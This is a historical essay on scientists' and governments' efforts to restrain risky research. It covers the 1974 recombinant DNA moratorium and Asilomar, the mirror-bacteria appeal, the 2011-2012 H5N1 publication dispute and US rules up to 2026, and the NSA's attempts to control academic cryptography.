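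Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. Both had helped to organise the Asilomar conference, and the signatories had no inspectors, so we can safely conclude only that no violation came to light. The actions of individual researchers at the time fit the claim. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he had already started, and argued for tighter restrictions in a 16-page memorandum. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was annoyed because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made it look like a ban on his long-standing research. He wrote to the journal that the Americans might have been less pompous.

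### Why a moratorium is not censorship

The biologists published a description of their technique, references to the key papers and a list of the experiments they thought most dangerous, whereas Szilard had tried to keep physicists from publishing a measurement. Curtiss sent molecular biologists around the world hundreds of copies of his memorandum on the conditions under which he thought *E. coli* might be hazardous.

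This openness made sense because the scientists feared accidents. A careful researcher who learns that an experiment is dangerous will avoid it or take precautions, so a warning works best when everyone reads it. If they had mainly feared deliberate misuse, publishing the same list would have helped an attacker choose where to start.

Open discussion also let sceptics test claims about the danger. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

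A moratorium can stop the research needed to measure the danger, a drawback that censorship lacks. Fredrickson observed that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that scientists had ruled out as hazardous.

The openness norm therefore changed little in 1974. Biologists gave up some of their freedom to choose experiments but still expected each other to share whatever they found. Restrictions on experiments and on publication can also occur together, as in 2012, when influenza researchers paused their experiments while others argued over whether to publish papers those researchers had already written.

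### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, roughly 90 from the United States and the rest from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. On the second day Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without imposing the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

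The main principle to emerge was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) described four levels of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
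| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria and plasmids poorly able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and plasmids |

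Some experiments stayed off limits for the time being, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Besides walls and air locks, the plan included "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, championed the idea. The participants agreed to give these safer organisms freely to any interested researcher, which made sharing materials a safety measure.

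On the last morning Brenner proposed a vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority said yes. Participants voted on the whole provisional statement just before lunch, amid some confusion. Only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

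### The 1976 guidelines

The new NIH advisory committee met immediately after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine explains in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* that these guidelines gave each type of experiment two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, with air locks and protective clothing. The biological rating ran from EK1, the ordinary K-12 strain, to EK3. EK2 required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required researchers to test the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

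A request among colleagues had become a condition of funding. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money, but it had no such power over private companies. Legislators proposed various stricter controls, but none became law.

The NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were small. By 1995, Berg and Singer reported, researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated. Secrecy about the bomb, by contrast, had continued after the war that justified it. The biologists' rules were easier to loosen partly because researchers could publish evidence that the rules were too strict.

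### How weapons stayed off the agenda

*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers, who knew that others might use recombinant DNA for weapons, deliberately kept the subject out of the meeting. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT and one of the organisers, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question.

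One working group believed that military use was perhaps the greatest danger, and wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning the construction of genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore said that opinion was split and that some people saw it as a matter of "rights of free inquiry". As a compromise, Berg proposed that some experiments should not go ahead with any containment then available. Most participants accepted this, and the published statement does not mention weapons.

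Governments were dealing with biological weapons separately, by treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after scientists met at Asilomar. In 1980 the parties agreed that it covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. But the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, had already started a secret programme to develop such weapons before the Asilomar meeting. A voluntary pause could not have stopped that programme. Cobb gives no sign that Soviet scientists took ideas from the Berg letter, though they could have read it.

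### Why researchers complied

Sincere concern partly explains why researchers observed the pause. Berg gave up his own experiment three years before the letter, although no rule required it, and this put him at a disadvantage. Yi argues that his restraint gave Boyer and Cohen, who worked with plasmids rather than tumour viruses, an opening to clone genes first. A general pause protected cautious researchers from such losses, because their rivals had to stop too. But concern doesn't explain everyone's behaviour, since by early 1975 Watson and others plainly thought the danger was exaggerated and were still observing the pause.

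The field was also small, and its leaders signed the letter. They included Boyer and Cohen, who had done the first cloning experiments, and Ronald Davis and David Hogness, who had unpublished results of their own. In 1939, by contrast, the laboratory most important to Szilard's plan had not joined it.

Some of the same people controlled the materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid used in the first experiments. They could ask what a colleague wanted the material for, but an earlier case at the NIH suggests that such control could be weak. Andrew Lewis, a virologist there, had been reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to take precautions, and in 1971 Watson listed ways to force him to hand them over. The NIH later let Lewis require a signed agreement, but Fredrickson reports that several recipients did not keep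 to it.

Fear of the law came later, on the third evening at Asilomar, when a panel of lawyers told the scientists that an injured technician might sue and that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson thought this strengthened their resolve to reach agreement the next morning. It may explain why so many voted for strict rules, but it does less to explain the seven-month pause before the meeting. Fear of the law could also be a reason to oppose strict rules. A day before the lawyers spoke, Lederberg had warned that one working group's detailed recommendations might become legislation.

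The limited scope and length of the pause probably mattered a great deal. The signatories named two types of experiment, left the rest of the field open and promised a meeting early the next year. A researcher who disagreed with them could wait a few months and then argue their case in person.

Events after 1976 support this view. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. He had apparently confused "approved" with "certified", but the laboratory kept working with the clones for about a month after discovering the breach, and only later destroyed them. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By then the rules had no fixed end date, but the commercial stakes had also risen, so this episode cannot show which change weakened compliance.

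### Patents during the pause

Yi's study shows how early those stakes appeared. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he had signed. Stanford filed the application in November, during the moratorium.

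The patent covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already done, and the filing deadline was about to pass, so the timing, though it looks bad, doesn't show that the pause was a commercial manoeuvre. In a memorandum two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers described a discussion of how other scientists would view Stanford's motives, since it was seeking a patent while its researchers told everyone else to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling, who had co-authored the first cloning paper and had refused to sign away his claim to be an inventor, asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, but Cohen would not discuss it.

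So biologists discussed the hazards openly, while those involved in the patent said little about it. Stanford later argued that the patent would help safety, because the university could license only companies that agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this controlled the race to clone insulin.

Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The company avoided the restrictions on natural human genes by building an insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated as less risky. Scheffler (2025) argues that the controversy over recombinant DNA enabled the commercial biotechnology industry rather than hindering it. For Genentech, at least, the rules influenced the choice of method but did not stop the work.

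### Who set the agenda

Berg chose the Asilomar participants, and nearly all of them were experts in the techniques under discussion. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away.

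The agenda was narrow as well. Baltimore excluded both weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, had suggested discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and the organisers did not invite him. Berg had encountered these subjects before. According to one account Cobb quotes, when Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, the students argued about ethics until midnight, though he would have preferred to discuss health hazards.

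Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that the omission was deliberate. They said that time at Asilomar was short and that the possible threat to public health was urgent, while the uses that worried critics were speculative and far off. They added that the scientists' candour had encouraged public debate and helped avoid restrictive legislation.

This is a reasonable defence for leaving out human genetic engineering, which nobody could do in 1975. It is less convincing for weapons, which Baltimore called a very serious issue, and for commerce, since Stanford had already filed its patent. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in three and a half days. It also left other people to raise the remaining questions, and several years of angry hearings, town meetings and proposed bills followed.

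### The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists also called for restraint in experiments rather than in publishing, asking researchers not to create mirror bacteria. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes their warning. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and known organisms generally use only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop such an infection.

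Berg and his co-signatories had asked for a short pause in work that laboratories could already do, whereas the mirror-life group wanted people to renounce indefinitely the creation of mirror life, which nobody can yet make. They also opposed building mirror bacteria with engineered safeguards unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would not be dangerous. That rules out lifting the restriction in the way that Brenner's weakened bacteria allowed in 1975.

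As of November 2026 nobody had created mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) puts it perhaps ten to 30 years away and describes the policy discussion as still emerging. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the view in its title, but finds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. Most biologists give up little by agreeing while nobody can yet make the organisms, so the appeal has not yet faced the pressure that the NIH rules met once the race for insulin began.

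## Redaction and controlled access: the H5N1 influenza papers, 2011 to 2012

By late 2011, two laboratories had already done the H5N1 influenza experiments that alarmed security experts, so the dispute was over what to publish. As a compromise, an advisory board to the US government proposed that journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, and that vetted scientists and health officials receive those details privately. The plan lasted just over three months. Nobody found a workable way to share the details, the board reversed its advice, and journals published revised versions of both papers in full.

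### The two papers and the biosecurity board

People rarely catch H5N1 bird flu, and most who do have had close contact with infected birds. More than half of the people known to have caught it had died, although the true death rate may be lower because the count misses people who never saw a doctor. The virus hardly ever passed between people, but health officials feared that it would evolve to spread easily among them.

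Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison led separate teams, both with NIH funding. Each team altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human influenza. Until then, nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to mammals in this way. The experiments did not show how the altered viruses would behave in people.

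Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" and describes the alarmed headlines that followed. Fouchier's virus later turned out to be less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and Kawaoka's killed none. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that Fouchier's virus killed only ferrets that researchers had dosed directly with very large amounts, not those that caught it from each other.

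Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both. The US government had set up the board after the 2001 anthrax attacks to advise it on research that others could misuse. Its members had security clearance, so they could see intelligence that a journal's referees could not. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) notes that the board had no legal authority to control the papers' publication or require changes.

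All 23 board members voted for redaction. The board also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety measures more fully. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the NIH, agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) described the recommendations as non-binding.

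The journals could have refused. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a paper on how an attacker could poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin, although HHS had asked it not to. This time both journals agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to get the full papers to people who needed them. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" covering all responsible scientists who requested the details for their work.

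### Why controlled access failed

The government never produced that plan. It had promised access for people with a "legitimate need", a narrower group than *Science* had in mind. Someone would have had to decide whether a virologist in Vietnam or a health ministry in Egypt qualified, check applicants' identities, and stop recipients from passing the details on. Giving enough people access to satisfy scientists would have spread the information widely, but strict limits might have shut out the people watching for outbreaks. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

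The Dutch government, meanwhile, treated Fouchier's manuscript as a possible export. European rules require a licence to export some information about dangerous pathogens, and sending a paper from Rotterdam to a journal in Washington can count as an export. In March 2012 the government said it was investigating whether it could use export controls to block publication, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota that publishes news on infectious disease. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers require a licence.

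Export law also complicated redaction. Such laws generally exempt public information, but details withheld from a paper lose that exemption. Sharing them privately with a foreign laboratory could therefore require a licence, even though publishing them would not. The board acknowledged that many of the unsolved questions about controlled access were legal.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts, mainly influenza researchers, to Geneva. They concluded that redaction was impractical and that the likely public health benefits of full publication outweighed the risk. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that they still wanted a delay of some months to explain the work to the public and allay fears about its safety. Paul Keim, the board's chairman, and US officials who attended still opposed full publication. David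 Fidler, an expert in international law, thought the other participants had accepted the delay in the hope that the US government would change its position.

By then many influenza researchers had read the papers. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the experiments should never have been funded, told Butler that restricting the papers would achieve little. He later said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he told Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In 1940 Gregory Breit's committee had often received fission papers before many physicists outside the authors' laboratories had seen them, whereas the biosecurity board was trying to restrict influenza results that one of their authors had already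 announced at a conference.

### The March 2012 votes

The US government asked the board to look again. On 29 and 30 March its members met in private, read revised versions of both papers, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

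The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) set out the majority's reasons:

- The revised papers did not appear to let anyone misuse the work in the near term, because neither seemed to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air.
- New data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help surveillance and preparation for a pandemic.
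- Countries need to cooperate against influenza, and they might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be withholding information useful to public health.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that his altered viruses were as harmful as the original H5N1. They also thought his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse the work. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

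The majority still favored some secrecy, and advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and transmissible between mammals through the air. The whole board also wanted the government to develop a controlled-access system quickly, because members expected more results that only some people should see.

On 20 April, NIH director Collins announced in *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012) that he and the health secretary agreed with the recommendations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

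### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, a board member who directed CIDRAP, objected to publishing Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he wrote to the NIH that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to *Nature*, and Maher describes it in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

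Osterholm complained that the meeting relied heavily on people who did this kind of research and had an interest in the result. The organisers had not invited the disinterested experts he had suggested. Speakers argued that the papers would help surveillance, but nobody who did frontline surveillance was there to say whether they would. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had attended.

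Osterholm also objected that the board could vote only for full publication or none, because officials had decided before the meeting that redaction was too difficult. He thought this only postponed the problem, since he had heard at the meeting that Fouchier already had another result that could raise the same questions.

The NIH had not responded when Maher's article appeared, and outsiders could not check the account because the meeting was closed. The board reported hearing from public health officials, journal editors and security experts as well as influenza researchers, but this does not answer the complaint that most of the influenza experts had a stake in the work. Osterholm also told Maher that he supported this kind of research.

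Holtcamp reports that the members had come to think the research less dangerous than it first seemed, but also quotes Berns as saying that they had found they "couldn't make redaction work". The lack of a redaction option can't fully explain the votes, because it applied equally to both papers and the votes differed. At least six members thought one paper was more dangerous than the other. Some of the twelve who supported publishing Fouchier's paper might still have preferred redaction if the government had offered it.

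### The arguments over publication

The main argument for publishing was that the details would help people watch for a pandemic. This depends on several premises:

1. Wild H5N1 viruses may acquire the same changes as the laboratory viruses.
2. People who test samples from birds, other animals and patients can recognise those changes.
3. They can do so early enough for a warning to be useful.
4. Health authorities will act on the warning, for example by strengthening vaccine stocks.

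Kawaoka told the board that circulating viruses needed very few further changes to spread between ferrets, which supported the first premise. The dissenters replied that evolution in the wild might take a different path, and that fixating on the laboratory changes could distract people from more important ones. They also doubted the third premise, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Maher mentions an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that surveillance programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data.

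Even if all four premises hold, they show only that surveillance laboratories should have the details, not that everyone should. The argument for full publication became much stronger once controlled access had failed, because publishing the details was then the only practical way to get them to those laboratories.

Opponents of publication worried most that an attacker would use the papers. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the board had asked whether they could help someone cause a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 influenza. Publication could have that effect only if the papers told a skilled reader enough to make the virus, the virus spread among people and killed them, and someone with the skill wanted to use it and could not get the information another way.

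Each step was open to doubt. Nobody knew whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread between people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to obtain and disperse anthrax and botulinum toxin. The one known biological attack by a terrorist group in the United States, which used *Salmonella* in salad bars, made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Holtcamp cites these cases in describing why Jonathan Suk, a social scientist, and his colleagues thought simple attacks deserved more attention than engineered pathogens. Withholding the details might not have kept them secret for long. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier told a podcast the two teams had found some of the same mutations. A third team might well have found them too.

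Still, a pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its probability might outweigh a modest gain in surveillance. The board's standard allowed for this by supporting unrestricted publication unless the information posed a significant, near-term risk of direct misuse, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. The members agreed on this standard but disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met it.

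Even without a malicious reader, publication could lead more laboratories to repeat or extend the experiments, and one of them might accidentally let a dangerous virus escape. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this concern as secondary for the board, at least at first. Safety standards varied widely even among laboratories with the same official rating, and the WHO meeting advised keeping the altered viruses in the two laboratories that already had them. In 2014, three incidents showed that leading institutions could make serious mistakes. US government laboratories shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1.

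Redaction would have only partly protected against accidents. Other virologists knew from the headline result that the experiment could work, and the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques. The risk of accidents is therefore a better reason to regulate experiments than to censor papers. Ebright opposed the research but saw little use in restricting the manuscripts.

### The researchers' own pause

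In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium, which Keim called "an Asilomar moment". They agreed to stop research that would make highly dangerous H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and not to experiment with live H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other influenza research continued.

Paul Berg and his colleagues, who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, had raised the alarm themselves. Fouchier, Kawaoka and the other signatories instead defended their influenza work as safe and important, and said they were pausing it because of the intense public debate. They wanted time to explain the research and to let governments and others discuss how to handle it.

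The 60 days ran out before those discussions were over. Participants at the WHO meeting had agreed to extend the pause until the safety and security conditions for the work had been reviewed. Governments disagreed about what those conditions should be. Canada restricted the work to laboratories with the highest safety rating, of which the world had only a few dozen, while the Dutch government stood by its decision to allow it at the second-highest level with extra precautions.

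After almost eight more months, three of the leading researchers called for the work to resume. They said the conditions for resuming "have been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. In January 2013, a year after the first announcement, the 39 signatories and one new colleague declared the moratorium over. It had lasted about six times as long as planned. The signatories decided for themselves when to end it, although they did so after the NIH held a workshop on new funding rules.

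### From papers to experiments

By March 2012 the board had concluded that funders and laboratories should consider the danger of research before the experiments began, rather than leaving control to start with a finished manuscript. The White House released a policy based on this idea on 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting. Epstein traces the American rules from that policy to 2024, and the table adds the policy of July 2026.

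| Date | Measure | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Federally funded work with any of 15 pathogens and toxins that might have one of seven effects, such as making them spread more easily |
| February 2013 | HHS framework for H5N1 | Whether HHS would fund work expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals |
| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | How universities and other institutions with federal money oversaw dual-use work |
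| October 2014 | Funding pause | Federal money for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible |
| December 2017 | HHS framework for enhanced pathogens | Whether HHS would fund research involving pathogens enhanced in ways that might cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Combined federal policy | Federally funded dual-use research and work on enhanced pandemic pathogens |
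| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | A ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and some foreign research |

The 2012 policy still allowed officials to request voluntary redaction, but they could also classify the work or withdraw its funding. When the NIH checked its own projects, it found fewer than ten that needed further measures.

Under the 2013 framework, HHS would fund work to make H5N1 more transmissible only if officials expected the researchers to share the results broadly, so that global health could benefit. Officials were supposed to reject a proposal if they thought its results would have to stay secret. The framework also required that the virus could evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the most important criterion, since a virus that would never arise in nature poses a threat only if a laboratory makes it. He criticises the 2024 policy for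 dropping this requirement.

These rules depended heavily on the agencies that funded the research. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that a federal review panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Under the 2024 policy, the funding agencies would still have decided which proposals needed the stricter review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter controls. The NIH then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspended other projects that met its definition. In July 2026 the White House replaced the earlier federal policies with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

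The 2026 policy bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it infects, so the ban would very probably have covered the 2011 ferret experiments, as it would the creation of mirror organisms, which the policy mentions explicitly. An independent body must review less certain cases and confirm that they fall outside the ban. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, and a ban on privately funded work would need new legislation.

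Journals have much more freedom than laboratories under this policy. The government suggests that editors consider stricter review for risky papers but does not require it. The summary in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the policy is not meant to impede publication. However, institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. A cautious university could read that duty broadly and make authors show that their papers are safe, and the openness norm would then break there without any official banning a paper.

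Scientists disagree about how far the new rules will reach. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

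Much depends on guidance that federal agencies had to write within 120 days, by mid-November 2026. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers in July that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay on hold until the agency set its own requirements. They were still on hold in September, and some had by then been stopped for more than a year, longer than the influenza researchers' voluntary pause.

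## Review by the state before publication: academic cryptography, 1977 to 1985

Unlike the biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had its own operations to protect when it sought to review research in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, so in the late 1970s it knew more about the subject than any university and had the most to lose from open research. It wanted legal power to restrict publication, but got a voluntary scheme under which authors could show it their papers and then ignore its advice.

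### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

Traditionally, two people who wanted to write in cipher first had to exchange a secret key, often by courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this exchange. In public-key cryptography, each person has two related keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner, who never shares the private key, can read it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) compares this to a mailbox with two combinations, one for putting messages in and another for taking them out.

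In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT designed RSA, a practical version of public-key cryptography. It relied on the fact that a computer could easily multiply two very large prime numbers, but nobody knew an efficient way to recover the primes from the product. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report after *Scientific American* described the system.

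Until then the American government had nearly monopolized serious cryptography. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), Hellman recalls colleagues telling him that he was crazy to compete with the NSA and that it would classify anything good he found. The agency did regard the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, though it acknowledged that the two men had worked without access to secret material. It also missed a chance to obstruct RSA when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, showed it Rivest's grant proposal. According to an internal NSA history, the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

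Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists three fears behind the government's efforts: foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, they might learn that their existing ciphers were weak, and publications might reveal something that endangered American codes. The last fear was greater because cipher machines stay in service for so long that a theoretical paper could compromise equipment the government did not plan to replace for decades. Some American equipment dated from just after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last through 2030.

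### The letter about export law

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about its publications and a symposium planned for October at Cornell University. He warned that cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of military equipment and related technical data, so publishing a paper that foreigners could read might count as exporting arms without a licence. Meyer gave only a home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA).

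Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether his group could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal but could not promise that a court would agree. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz said the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz advised against letting the graduate students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig present their own work, because they weren't employees and a long court case could do more damage to a young researcher. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

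Inman, the vice admiral who had become the NSA's director that summer, denied that the agency was behind the letter, which academics had taken as an official threat, and a Senate committee agreed that Meyer had acted alone. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal history that the NSA later declassified, also says that Meyer wrote on his own initiative. But it adds that the agency was hunting "diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public and that using ITAR was one of the proposals, so the academics were right about what the agency wanted.

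### Secrecy orders and research grants

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government a stronger power, but only over people who applied for patents. If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep it secret.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order included no explanation of why the device was dangerous, how long the secrecy would last or whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order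 in June and theirs in October.

Inman told *Science* that Davida's order was a mistake by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in print. He had personally approved the other order, on the scrambler. NSA reviewers had disagreed about whether it needed protection, and Inman thought that in such cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". That made secrecy the default in doubtful cases, but only for patent applications. He also said that Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in a journal instead. He was probably right, which meant that the law put most pressure on researchers who sought patents.

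The NSA also tried to gain influence over grants. Two of its officials visited the NSF in April 1977 and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had already looked for a law giving the NSA sole authority to fund such research and found none. The NSF agreed to send proposals to the NSA for technical comment, but refused to accept secret reviews, which an NSF official described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

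In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money, fearing that the agency would classify his results. The NSF gave him the grant in December, on the condition that he let it review any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest's grant in 1981. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and saw no need for a contractual duty.

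### Inman's argument

No NSA director had given a press interview until Inman spoke to *Science* in October 1978. He then gave a public speech in January 1979 and testified to Congress in March 1980.

He began with the claim that the NSA could read some foreign messages and that this benefited the country. He could give no examples in public, but said the agency would hardly still be doing this work if it never succeeded.

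He then argued that open research put this at risk. If university mathematicians rediscovered and published the NSA's methods of attack, foreign governments would repair their ciphers. The mathematicians might also rediscover and publish the principles of American cipher machines, which opponents could use to attack those machines.

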